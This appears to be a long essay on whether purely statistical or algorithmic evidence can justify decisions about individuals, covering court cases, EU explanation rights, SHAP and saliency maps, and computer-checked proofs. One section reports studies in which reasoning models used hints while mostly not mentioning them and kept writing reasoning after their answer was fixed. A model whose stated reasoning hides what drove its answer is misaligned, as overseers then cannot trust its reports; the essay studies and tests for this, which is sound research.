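1. If someone should receive a resource because they have some feature, that feature is what merits the resource.
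2. Anyone who allocates a resource on merit must be justified in believing that the person has the feature.
3. Purely statistical evidence does not justify this belief.
4. A decision-maker who has only purely statistical evidence from an algorithm therefore cannot meet the requirement.
5. So nobody should allocate resources on such evidence alone.

For the second premise, Holm draws on the philosopher Lara Buchak's analysis of blame. In one example, someone's phone disappears from a room where only Jake and Barbara were present, and men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones. The owner should not assign Jake ten-elevenths of the blame. The owner first has to settle whether Jake stole the phone and, if he did, blame him according to how bad the theft was. Holm thinks allocating a resource involves the same two steps.

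One of Holm's test cases is modelled on IDx-DR. A diabetic patient called Harry scores 2 out of 10, meaning that 2 in 10 patients with similar retinal images have retinopathy. The software classes him as negative, and the clinic tells him to come back in a year. If the argument is sound, the clinic should not do this. Holm finds that conclusion "hard to accept", and so treats the argument as one reason against purely statistical decisions, a reason that gains in accuracy or efficiency can outweigh.

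The second premise looks weakest in this case. Blaming Jake involves judging that he is a thief, but a doctor can refer Harry to a specialist without believing that he is ill, because the examination is meant to find out. If Harry has a 20% chance of a disease that can blind him, the obvious complaint is that the clinic should lower its threshold for referral. Doctors recommend regular eye examinations for everyone with diabetes because they are all at risk, whereas Holm would say that only patients who have the eye disease merit the examination. The premise is more plausible for decisions that treat a question as settled, such as convicting a defendant or finding that a parent has mistreated a child.

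### Does refusing statistics cause more mistakes?

The standard objection to Holm's position is that it sacrifices accuracy. Suppose 1,000 people watch a rodeo and only 100 have paid. If the organisers sued every spectator, courts that accepted the statistic would reach 900 correct verdicts and 100 wrong ones, while courts that refused it would reach only 100 correct verdicts and 900 wrong ones.

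Enoch and colleagues ask which of two criminal justice systems people would choose for their children. One convicts only on evidence that meets philosophers' standards, while the other convicts fewer innocent people. Enoch and colleagues would choose the second. Holm replies that a decision about what someone merits needs more than a good bet about the facts. This explains why someone might feel wronged by a statistical decision, but it seems unlikely to console an innocent person whom the first system convicted and the second would have acquitted.

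*Accuracy and Statistical Evidence* argues that courts don't always sacrifice accuracy when they prefer witnesses to statistics. Suppose courts convict only when guilt is at least 80% likely, and can punish only a fixed number of gatecrashers a year, far fewer than the number who meet that standard. The number of mistakes then depends on how far above 80% the evidence tends to be. The ability to recognise faces is fairly stable in each person, so some witnesses will be much better than others. If the average probability of guilt is 90% when witnesses meet the standard and 82% when crowd statistics do, 100 convictions based on witnesses will include about 10 mistakes, and 100 based on statistics about 18.

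This is a good reason to prefer witnesses when a court has plenty of both witnesses and statistics, but not to ignore a statistic when there is no other evidence. It may even support using algorithms, because a good one also gives some people scores far above the threshold.

### A recidivism score and a DNA match

A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison for offences connected with a drive-by shooting. The judge relied partly on COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates a person's risk of reoffending from 137 pieces of information in their criminal record and an interview. Loomis objected that he had a right to an individualised sentence, but the state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Justice Ann Walsh Bradley agreed that the score described people with similar histories and not Loomis in particular, but held that judges could use it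 alongside other evidence as long as it was not decisive.

Schmidt and colleagues think such a score cannot justify a severe sentence because it lacks normic support, meaning that nothing would need explaining if a person with a high score never offended again. They contrast the score with a mother's account of her son's years of harder drugs and worsening trouble with the law. If he suddenly stopped offending, people would look for a reason, such as a religious conversion. They admit that such testimony may be unreliable. They also put the accuracy of COMPAS at only about 65%, and worry that judges will give too much weight to an apparently objective number.

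Chiao's discussion of bail suggests a reply. In a bail hearing, the court has to decide whether the accused poses a high risk of fleeing or offending, not whether the accused will do so. Evidence about frequencies suits a question about risk. A judge who considers a person's job, record and drug use also relies on generalisations, and usually nobody has tested them.

The reply is convincing about evidence, but it does not answer a complaint about fairness. The philosopher Renée Jorgensen argues that features people cannot control should not make them serve longer sentences for the benefit of others. Her objection would apply even to a perfectly accurate risk score.

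In 2012, police arrested Martell Chubbs for a 1977 murder in California (*People v. Chubbs*). DNA from the scene matched his profile in a national database, and nothing else connected him to the crime. The laboratory that first analysed the sample estimated that one in 10,000 black people would match it by chance. A program called TrueAllele later calculated that the match was 1.62 quintillion times more probable than a coincidental match with an unrelated black person. A court convicted Chubbs in 2016.

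Schmidt and colleagues turn TrueAllele's figure of 1.62 quintillion into a probability of guilt. They assume that any of about 800,000 black men in California could have left the DNA, so the initial odds that Chubbs left it are 1 in 800,000. Multiplying those odds by TrueAllele's figure gives odds of about two trillion to one that he did.

With the laboratory's earlier figure, the same calculation gives odds of 1 to 80, or a probability of about 1.2%, because around 80 other men would match by chance. The case depends almost entirely on which figure is right. Schmidt and colleagues assume for their argument that TrueAllele's figure is right, but point out that its maker treats the code as a trade secret, which makes it hard for defendants to challenge. Even the larger figure accounts only for chance matches. As Ross notes, such estimates leave out contaminated samples and laboratory mistakes,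 which must be far more common than one in two trillion.

Schmidt and colleagues think that, if the figure is right, the match can satisfy Smith's test after all. The best explanation of the match is that Chubbs left the DNA, because the alternative requires an unknown killer and an enormous coincidence. They argue that evidence normally supports the claim that best explains it.

But a coincidence is a bad explanation here only because it is so improbable. If 80 other men would match, one more coincidental match would not be surprising. The comparison with COMPAS also mixes two differences, because the DNA evidence is both far stronger and of a different kind. The difference in kind seems to be the one Thomson identified. The killer left the DNA while committing the crime, whereas a future offence cannot have contributed to Loomis's score.

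### Is a scan purely statistical evidence?

Holm describes diagnostic software as assigning Harry to a group of patients with similar images and reporting how common the disease is in that group. On this description, the software's output is as statistical as the 99% figure in the prison yard case.

The description omits that the image came from Harry's own eye. If he has retinopathy, damaged vessels in that eye leak deposits, the deposits appear in the photograph, and the software responds to them. This is the kind of causal connection Thomson wanted. The result is also sensitive in Enoch and colleagues' sense if the software would probably have cleared Harry had he been healthy. Specificity, which was about 90% in the IDx-DR trial, gives a rough estimate of that probability. A false alarm would often have an explanation too, such as the shiny membrane in younger eyes that resembles those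 deposits. A witness's accuracy is a statistic just as the software's is, and people don't call testimony purely statistical for that reason.

All this assumes that the software responds to signs of disease. Of the two chest X-ray models described earlier that both score 90%, one responds to the appearance of the lungs and the other only to which scanner was used. The second model's output would be the same if this patient were healthy. It shows only that the patient belongs to a group in which pneumonia is common, so the patient is in the same position as the prisoner in the yard. Since the two models have the same test score, we can tell which kind of evidence each provides only by knowing what it responds to.

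A result can be about the right person and still be weak evidence. Where retinopathy is uncommon, most of IDx-DR's "detected" results are false alarms. A doctor deciding whether to believe a result therefore needs both its predictive value and a reason to think that the software is responding to signs of the disease.

### When refusing statistics is unjust

Most of this debate concerns the risk of wronging a defendant. Ross's *Justice in Epistemic Gaps* considers the people who lose when courts refuse statistics. Many British workers developed the cancer mesothelioma after several employers had negligently exposed them to asbestos. A common medical theory held that a single asbestos fibre could cause the disease, which would make one employer responsible, but nobody could show which one. Under the ordinary rules, every claim would have failed, but from 2002 the courts let workers recover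 full compensation from any employer that had materially increased their risk.

In California, women whose mothers had taken the drug DES in pregnancy developed cancer decades later, when they could no longer find out which company had made the pills. The court in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* made the manufacturers pay in proportion to their market shares. If a company had sold 30% of the pills and there were 1,000 victims, it would pay the damages of about 300 victims, which is roughly the harm it had caused. Companies would pay some women whom their own pills had not harmed, but otherwise no victim would have been compensated.

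Ross also argues that courts cannot hedge on statistical evidence as a cautious individual does. A court has to decide for one side, and if it refuses to act on the statistic, it decides for the defendant.

These are strong arguments against a general ban, but they don't support convicting the prisoners. The companies had all behaved negligently, while one prisoner had done nothing wrong. Courts can also divide damages in proportion to probability, which they cannot do with guilt. Ross limits the argument about asbestos and DES to civil law, and elsewhere argues only that purely statistical evidence is sometimes enough. Even a very strong statistic about women and theft, for example, should not be enough to convict an individual woman, because repeated use of such figures would oppress a whole group.

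Refusing statistical evidence can protect officials as well as defendants. Chiao describes *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), in which a man on death row in Georgia presented a study indicating that people who killed white victims were far more likely to be sentenced to death than people who killed black victims. The US Supreme Court rejected his claim by five votes to four because he could not show that anyone had discriminated in his own case.

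Chiao's broader defence of algorithms uses a different idea of tracking the truth. Enoch and colleagues consider what would have happened in one case if the facts had been different. Chiao looks at how well a method separates true claims from false ones over many cases, as researchers do with medical tests. This explains the problem with the prison yard without rejecting statistics in general. Convicting everyone in the yard catches all 99 attackers but does not clear the innocent prisoner, so the rule's specificity is zero, whereas a good diagnostic program clears most healthy people.

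But the result depends on which prisoners one counts, as Chiao recognises. If the prison holds 1,000 people and everyone outside the yard is innocent, the same rule clears 900 of the 901 innocent prisoners. Its specificity rises to 99.9%, but the innocent prisoner in the yard is no better off. Similarly, ranking chest X-rays by hospital alone predicted pneumonia well but could not distinguish between patients at the same hospital. To justify decisions about individuals in Chiao's way, a developer should therefore show that the system can tell apart people who share the obvious risk factors.

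### Reasons and the chance to object

Suppose a hospital has one liver and two patients who need it, and a black-box AI system ranks one above the other. The patient who loses out might object that the ranking is probably wrong, and good evidence of the system's accuracy would answer that objection. The patient might also object that nobody explained the ranking or offered a chance to correct mistakes in it. Accuracy does not answer this second objection, because it is about how the hospital treated the patient.

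In *"Just" accuracy?*, Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022) make this distinction in reply to Alex London. They agree that accuracy is essential for getting the most benefit from scarce organs. But they argue that a fair procedure also requires explanations, so that patients can see that the decision was not arbitrary and others can look for bias and hold someone responsible.

This requirement could lead to more deaths. If a black box would save five more lives a year than a system people can understand, five patients a year would die for the sake of a fairer procedure, and they have a claim to fair treatment too. Rueda and colleagues note that accuracy and explainability do not always conflict, and offer recommendations for hospitals considering systems that nobody can explain. A published formula can also have unfair outcomes. Doctors have long ranked liver patients with one called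 MELD, and women have died on the waiting list more often than men with the same score. But critics can at least see which measurements produced the ranking.

The complaints about procedure and evidence are separate, and resolving one may not resolve the other. A court could explain its verdict to the prisoner in the yard in a single sentence, but that would not improve the evidence. In the DES cases, the evidence was purely statistical, but the companies knew its basis and could show that their market share misrepresented the harm they had caused. In Chubbs's case, the evidence may have been overwhelming, but he could not examine the program that produced it.

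### The right to an explanation in the EU

European law gives people some procedural rights of this kind. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person. It also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

*Automated credit assessment* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the EU, describes how an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case, her credit score was good. Dun & Bradstreet did not adequately explain to her how it had reached its assessment.

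In February 2025, the court ruled that she was entitled to know which of her personal data the company had used and how, in terms she could understand. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be appropriate, and could help a customer notice that the company had the wrong address. A company that cites trade secrets must still show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

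Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions that have serious effects and rely on a high-risk AI system. It covers most of the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes fields such as employment, education and credit. The organisation using the system has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. *EU AI Act Article 86*, from agentliability-eu.pages.dev, points out that the right includes decisions a person makes with the help of AI, which the GDPR's rule on fully automated decisions does not cover.

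Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. A July 2026 amendment to the Act postponed the main requirements for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, but the amended *Article 113*, which sets the dates, does not postpone the chapter that contains Article 86. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* also says that dates the amendments do not address stay the same. However, the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. Until those rules apply, a company could argue that no system falls under Article 86, and it is unclear whether a court would agree.

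Article 86 would not normally help a patient whom retinal screening software wrongly cleared. The right it grants covers only systems under Annex III of the Act, and medical devices come under Annex I, as Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* notes. The patient might have a claim under the GDPR if the software made the decision alone, but might have neither right if a doctor made the final decision based on the software's output.

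## What do explanations add to measured accuracy?

A developer could use an explanation to find a system's faults before release, a doctor to decide whether to accept a particular result, and a patient to challenge that result. These uses have different requirements, so an explanation that helps a developer look for faults may mislead a doctor, and one that reassures a patient may be untrue.

### Models that people can read

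An interpretable model, such as a short list of rules or a table of points to add up, is simple enough for people to follow its actual computation. Cynthia Rudin gives the example of a list of three rules that uses only age, sex and number of previous offences. It predicted rearrest in Florida about as accurately as COMPAS, the program that produced Eric Loomis's risk score.

A defendant could apply those rules by hand, notice that a clerk had entered the wrong age, or argue that sex should not count. But the list, though readable, is wrong about as often as COMPAS.

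Rudin's case against post hoc explanations is mostly logical. A separate method produces these explanations by approximating the black box after it has given its output. If the approximation were perfect, people could use it instead of the black box. Rudin concludes that post hoc explanations must be wrong about some cases. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026) quote this argument and try to answer it in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*. If a readable approximation gives the same verdict as the black box for 95% of patients, then for one patient in 20 it explains a verdict that the black box did not give. Even when the verdicts match, the approximation may have reached its verdict for different reasons.

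Readable models are hard to build for images because a pixel means almost nothing by itself. Developers of image software therefore mostly use black boxes and try to explain them afterwards.

### Sharing out the credit with SHAP

Feature attribution methods give each input a number for its contribution to the output. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), one of the most popular, adapts a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing winnings among cooperating players.

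Suppose a model reports pneumonia if the X-ray came from a portable scanner, or if the patient has both a shadow on the lung and a fever. The scanner rule is a shortcut, like the hospital markers described earlier. The model reports pneumonia for a patient who has a shadow but no fever, and whose X-ray came from a portable scanner.

Three yes-or-no features make eight combinations, and the model reports pneumonia for five of them. If a pneumonia report counts as 1 and a clear result as 0, the model's average output is 0.625 when all eight combinations are equally common. This patient's output is 1, so SHAP divides the difference of 0.375 among the three features by adding the patient's features one at a time and recording how the average output changes.

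| Features known so far | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.625 |
| Shadow | 0.75 |
| No fever | 0.5 |
| Shadow and no fever | 0.5 |
| Portable scanner, with or without the others | 1 |

The size of each change depends on the order. Adding the scanner first raises the average by 0.375. Adding it second raises the average by 0.25 if the shadow came first and by 0.5 if the absence of fever did. Adding it last always raises the average by 0.5. SHAP takes the mean over all six possible orders:

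- portable scanner: (0.375 + 0.375 + 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) ÷ 6 = +0.417
- shadow: (0.125 + 0.125 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0) ÷ 6 = +0.042
- no fever: (−0.125 − 0.125 − 0.25 + 0 + 0 + 0) ÷ 6 = −0.083

SHAP assigns the scanner by far the largest value, which would rightly worry a developer. The other two values are easy to misread. The shadow's value is positive and the value for "no fever" is negative, but changing either one alone would not have changed the pneumonia result. SHAP explains how an output differs from an average, but people often want to know what would happen if one feature were different.

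The attributions also depend on which patients are used to compute the average prediction. In a clinic that has only portable scanners, this model reports pneumonia in everybody. If a developer uses that clinic's patients for the comparison, the average is already 1, so there is no difference to divide among the features and every feature scores zero. The developer would then see no sign of the shortcut in the clinic where it does the most harm.

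Oh's *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) collects evidence against post hoc explanation methods, including a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that SHAP and similar methods can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring how a neural network behaves. Oh still defends post hoc methods as a source of hypotheses for scientists to test, and points out that methods designed for one specific question can be much more reliable than general-purpose ones.

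### Finding the features that were enough

A logical explanation identifies a set of features whose values guarantee the output, whatever values the other features take. The set must also be minimal, so removing any feature would break the guarantee.

If the patient in the example is still X-rayed on a portable scanner, the model reports pneumonia for all four combinations of shadow and fever, so "portable scanner" is a complete explanation. "Shadow and no fever" is not, because the model would not report pneumonia for the same patient on a fixed scanner. Another patient might have a shadow, a fever, and an X-ray from a fixed scanner. The explanation for that patient is "shadow and fever", since neither is enough alone and the scanner makes no difference.

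This exposes the fault more clearly than SHAP does. For the first patient, the state of the lungs was irrelevant, so the shadow gets no credit. The guarantee covers only what the model will output, and that output may be wrong.

Exactly faithful explanations can be hard to compute. Checking four combinations is easy, but 30 free yes-or-no features have more than a billion. Some methods avoid trying them all, but Oh cites proofs that finding explanations that are both simple and exactly faithful is intractable for most non-trivial models. Developers can settle for an "anchor", a set of features that nearly always fixes the output in a sample of cases, but this replaces the guarantee with another statistical estimate.

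A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would have altered the output. Here, the model would have cleared the patient if the X-ray had come from a fixed scanner. Anyone who can run the model can check this directly.

### Saliency maps

For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, a coloured overlay that marks the areas with the most influence on the output. One way to make one is to calculate how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker.

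Rudin objects that these maps explain nothing "except where the network is looking". If a map marks the lower left lung, the network may have responded to an infection there or mistaken a healthy structure for one. IDx-DR probably mistook a shiny membrane for retinal deposits, and such a map would make that error look like a success because the software was responding to the relevant part of the eye.

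Some maps meant to show which parts of a picture a network uses fail to do so. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned settings of image networks with random numbers and made the maps again. Some methods gave very different maps, as they should. Others still traced the object in the picture, although the networks could no longer recognise anything, so those maps depended mainly on the picture.

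*Keeping AI in medicine and radiology within the framework of scientific method* (Pesapane and Sardanelli, 2025) describes why this matters to radiologists. A network might use a real sign of disease that has no medical name, such as a texture in breast tissue, or it might use a scanner logo. A plausible explanation might also have little to do with the network's computation. Radiologists often can't tell these situations apart using saliency maps.

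### The written reasoning of language models

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning can state an argument that a doctor or lawyer can follow, so it seems a much better explanation than a coloured patch, but it may leave out whatever produced the answer.

Researchers test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful by asking a question twice, the second time with a hint that a particular answer is right. If the model switches to that answer, the hint evidently influenced it, and faithful reasoning would mention the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models that used a hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time. Those models are now old, and models can easily use a hint without any reasoning, so the figure probably does not apply to harder tasks.

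*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work showing that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer. It also cites a 2026 study of "performative" reasoning, in which models kept writing long after their answer was fixed. These findings suggest that the written steps of a complicated dose calculation deserve more weight than a paragraph about why an X-ray looks abnormal.

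*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* tests whether a model relies on the steps in its reasoning by inserting errors into them and observing what follows. If the model still reaches the right answer, it was not relying on the step with the error.

*Position* (2026) describes a test of the reasons a model gives. Suppose a model recommends admitting a patient and its reasoning treats low oxygen as decisive. A tester can change the oxygen level to normal and ask again. If the model still recommends admission, low oxygen was not the deciding factor. A hospital could run this test without access to the model's internal workings. *Position* proposes training models to pass such tests.

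Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can look for the problem more directly. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translate a model's internal activity into words as the model writes, then train a classifier to detect where the written reasoning becomes unfaithful.

Faithfulness only means that the stated reasons really drove the answer. They can still be bad reasons, which somebody has to notice.

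### Do people notice?

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an experiment on this question in 2023. They gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays and test results. Clinicians saw an AI model's predictions for some of these cases, and about half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw saliency maps.

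Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from deliberately biased ones. One biased model reported a high likelihood of pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how the maps showed this bias by highlighting signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

The clinicians' diagnoses were right 73% of the time without AI. The table shows how the models changed that figure, in percentage points.

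| Model | Prediction only | Prediction with saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The maps appeared to protect against the biased models by about two points, but this could be due to chance. The confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the experiment did not rule out a modest benefit. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of participants did not know that AI models could be systematically biased, and better training might have helped them.

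Two later experiments look more encouraging. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, and 48 Siemens factory workers looked for defects in 200 pictures of circuit boards. Everyone saw the AI's score for each image, and a randomly chosen group also saw a saliency map.

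| Measure | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with map | Factory workers, score only | Factory workers, with map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 72.4% | 82.1% | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 57.7% | 50.8% | 86.4% | 96.9% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of a person's accuracy on images with a problem and on images without one. It was 4.7 percentage points higher among radiologists with maps than among radiologists without them. Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms. The published figures imply that radiologists with maps correctly cleared about 77% of the X-rays without lesions, compared with about 68% for radiologists without maps.

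Radiologists with maps were also less likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong. This difference may mean little, because Senoner and colleagues report no significance test for it and, judging by their accuracy figures, the AI was wrong about only five of the 50 X-rays. But the experiment gives no evidence that maps helped radiologists reject wrong outputs. Hatherley and colleagues say it does, but the sentence they quote from Senoner and colleagues' discussion fits only the results for factory workers.

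Accuracy can rise even if people become worse at catching the system's mistakes. In 1,000 cases like the radiologists', the AI would be right about 900 times. At the rates in the table, radiologists shown maps would accept about 87 more correct outputs and 7 more wrong ones. This tradeoff is good if all errors are equally harmful, but much less attractive if the radiologist is there to catch the rare dangerous mistake.

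### The average benefit is small

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), the newest meta-analysis, combines 33 studies of classification tasks. AI advice with an explanation improved people's performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help. Compared with AI advice alone, the improvement was only 0.09 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.16. If people's scores had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that would be a gain of about one percentage point.

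Even this may overstate the improvement. It was 0.05 in the studies with a low risk of bias, and could have been zero, compared with 0.28 in those with a high risk. The type of explanation made no significant difference, although Haag compared only feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples of similar cases.

Reviews of medical studies report similar results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies that measured performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons, whose accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions. Adding saliency maps raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain could be due to chance. *How explainable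 AI affects human performance*, a review of 68 user studies of saliency maps, found that the maps commonly had no effect or even worsened performance.

### When explanations help and when they mislead

In several recent experiments, explanations made people more confident or more willing to follow the AI without making them better at recognising its mistakes. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that people answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, while their confidence rose. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model increased reliance on the AI, and much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. This finding is exploratory, but worrying for systems that write fluently.

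Other results are less alarming but give little reason to treat explanations as a safeguard. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. In *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (2024), Cecil, Lermer and colleagues ran five experiments on hiring decisions with 1,403 students and human resources employees, and found that explanations did not reduce the harm done by wrong advice.

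The Siemens workers did much better, perhaps because they could compare each marked spot with a picture of a faultless product shown beside the image. If the AI had marked a good component, they could see that within seconds. The radiologists had no equivalent picture of the patient's lungs without a lesion.

People may also need to learn which explanations to believe. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed 74 studies that compared people using AI with the better of the two working alone. When people saw explanations but never learned the right answers, the combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. When they did learn the right answer after each case, it did better by 0.3, although the uncertainty interval included zero. Only ten studies gave this feedback and none varied it at random, so other differences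 between the studies may explain the result. If feedback is the cause, cancer screening is a difficult setting for explanations, because a radiologist may not find out for years that a woman given the all-clear had cancer.

Giving people the underlying evidence is another option. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people whether they would use an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims or do more research. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group saw explanations of the verdicts, another saw explanations of the system's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score. Everyone could open the two documents the system had based each verdict on.

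People accepted wrong verdicts 39% of the time with verdict explanations, 32% with uncertainty explanations and 36% with neither. These differences could be due to chance. Participants said they had used the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source. Without explanations, 83% of people opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that received them, so explanations seem to have replaced some of the checking.

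Because all three groups had the documents, the experiment cannot show how much the documents improved decisions, but an early trial of the task is suggestive. When Warren and colleagues asked participants only whether each claim was true, participants often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers had to redesign the task to make participants pay attention to the AI.

An explanation is most likely to help someone reject a wrong output when it points them to something they can check themselves. Otherwise, it mainly gives them another reason to accept the output.

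### Critics and defenders of post hoc explanations

Boris Babic and colleagues call post hoc explanations "fool's gold". They argue that these explanations are rationalisations that satisfy people's wish to examine a system without improving their understanding of it.

Hatherley had earlier argued, with Sparrow and Howard, for interpretable models, but the 2026 paper defends post hoc explanations as a partial remedy. One of its arguments is that human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgements either, and people rely on them anyway. This is true, but a patient can ask a doctor follow-up questions, and other doctors know from experience where such judgements tend to go wrong. The mismatch may also be a reason to trust doctors' explanations less.

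Another argument draws on Páez's observation that scientists learn a great deal from models that are literally false. A post hoc explanation could likewise be inaccurate in detail and still help people predict a system's behaviour. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its inputs changed. Judging explanations by whether they help people predict is sensible, but some explanations fail that test. Someone who read the SHAP numbers for the pneumonia patient as predictions would wrongly expect the shadow to matter.

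Hatherley and colleagues accept that explanations can encourage overconfidence and suggest ways to limit it. For example, software could make doctors record their own judgement or wait 30 seconds before they see the AI's advice.

Both sides are partly right. Rudin's argument shows that no approximation can be faithful in every case, but one can still help on average. However, Hatherley and colleagues' best evidence for the benefit is an experiment in which people made fewer errors with explanations, and that is also statistical validation, of the system, the explanation and the user together. A hospital that adds explanations to a tested system has changed the procedure and needs to test it again.

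### Finding faults before release

Explanations are most useful during development. A developer can look at explanations for thousands of cases and investigate anything odd, whereas a doctor has a few minutes to accept or reject the output for one patient. If an explanation turns out to be wrong, the developer loses an afternoon. Developers caught the asthma rule at this stage because they could read it, before any hospital sent a patient home because of it.

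Explanations are better for investigating a suspected fault than for discovering an unsuspected one. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* notes that developers use explanations for debugging, but cites evidence that they are ineffective at finding spurious correlations. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues found that post hoc methods were poor at revealing a shortcut when users did not already know what it was, especially if it was hard to see, like a slight blur. Saliency maps that reveal no shortcut are therefore weak evidence that a network has none.

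Pesapane and Sardanelli want developers to test what a model relies on. Developers can remove or alter a suspect feature and see whether the output changes, feed in a feature that should carry no information about the disease, or check whether accuracy holds across scanners and hospitals. An explanation then only has to suggest the right test, because the evidence comes from the test's result. For example, if a map highlights the metal token in the corner of an X-ray, a developer can cover the token and run the network again.

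### Giving reasons to the person affected

People who receive a decision need the reasons that actually determined it. Hatherley and colleagues describe a manager who rejects an employee's proposal because it threatens the manager's position, but says there is no money. The shortage is real and would justify the refusal, but an employee who found the money would still be turned down. Similarly, if a bank gives an applicant a plausible but unfaithful explanation, the applicant may try to fix the wrong thing.

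An interpretable model meets this need best, because the applicant can work through the rules that produced the decision. For a black box, a counterfactual is usually safer than an attribution, because the bank can run the system on the changed application and confirm that the result changes.

One true counterfactual may still leave out other factors that affected the decision. A bank might refuse a loan that it would have approved if the applicant had a higher income or a different postcode. If the bank mentions only the income, the applicant will not know that the postcode also mattered and so cannot argue that it should not.

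## When can a proof or a checkable answer replace a track record?

Anyone can confirm that 8,633 is 89 × 97 by multiplying, even if the person who found those factors is usually wrong. When people can check an answer directly, they don't need to know how often its source has been right or how the source arrived at it.

### A proof that nobody had to take on trust

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. It was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

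In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day. They had confirmed four things:

- the formal statement of the hypothesis is correct
- the code compiles
- the theorem the code proves is exactly that statement
- several separate checking programs accept the proof

None of these four conditions concerns Claude's past accuracy. A model that had failed at every earlier problem could have met them all, and a perfect record would not have guaranteed that.

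Mathematicians were justified in believing the theorem before they had an explanation of it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports an independent check that found no errors in 1.48 million declarations. Rubinstein also began a guide for human readers, but its 265-page second version still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove.

Without such a check, readers have to rely on a track record. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 400 of them without Lean code. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, the company has retracted three of those 400 because of a sign error. That suggests a low error rate, but readers can't tell from it which of the other papers might be wrong.

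### What people still have to trust

Relying on a computer-checked proof still requires trusting the checker. In Lean, a small program called the kernel has to approve every proof. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple sequence of whole numbers. Lean accepted the disproof even though it was invalid, because it exploited a missing check in the kernel (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). A week-old version of nanoda, a separately written checker, also accepted it because of a different bug.

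In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026), Lawrence Paulson wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error missed by a kernel, the core program that checks proofs. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, replies that the false proof needed two distinct bugs, and that the one in nanoda, an independent checker, had already been fixed. A second checker makes a false proof harder to construct, but there is little evidence of how much harder.

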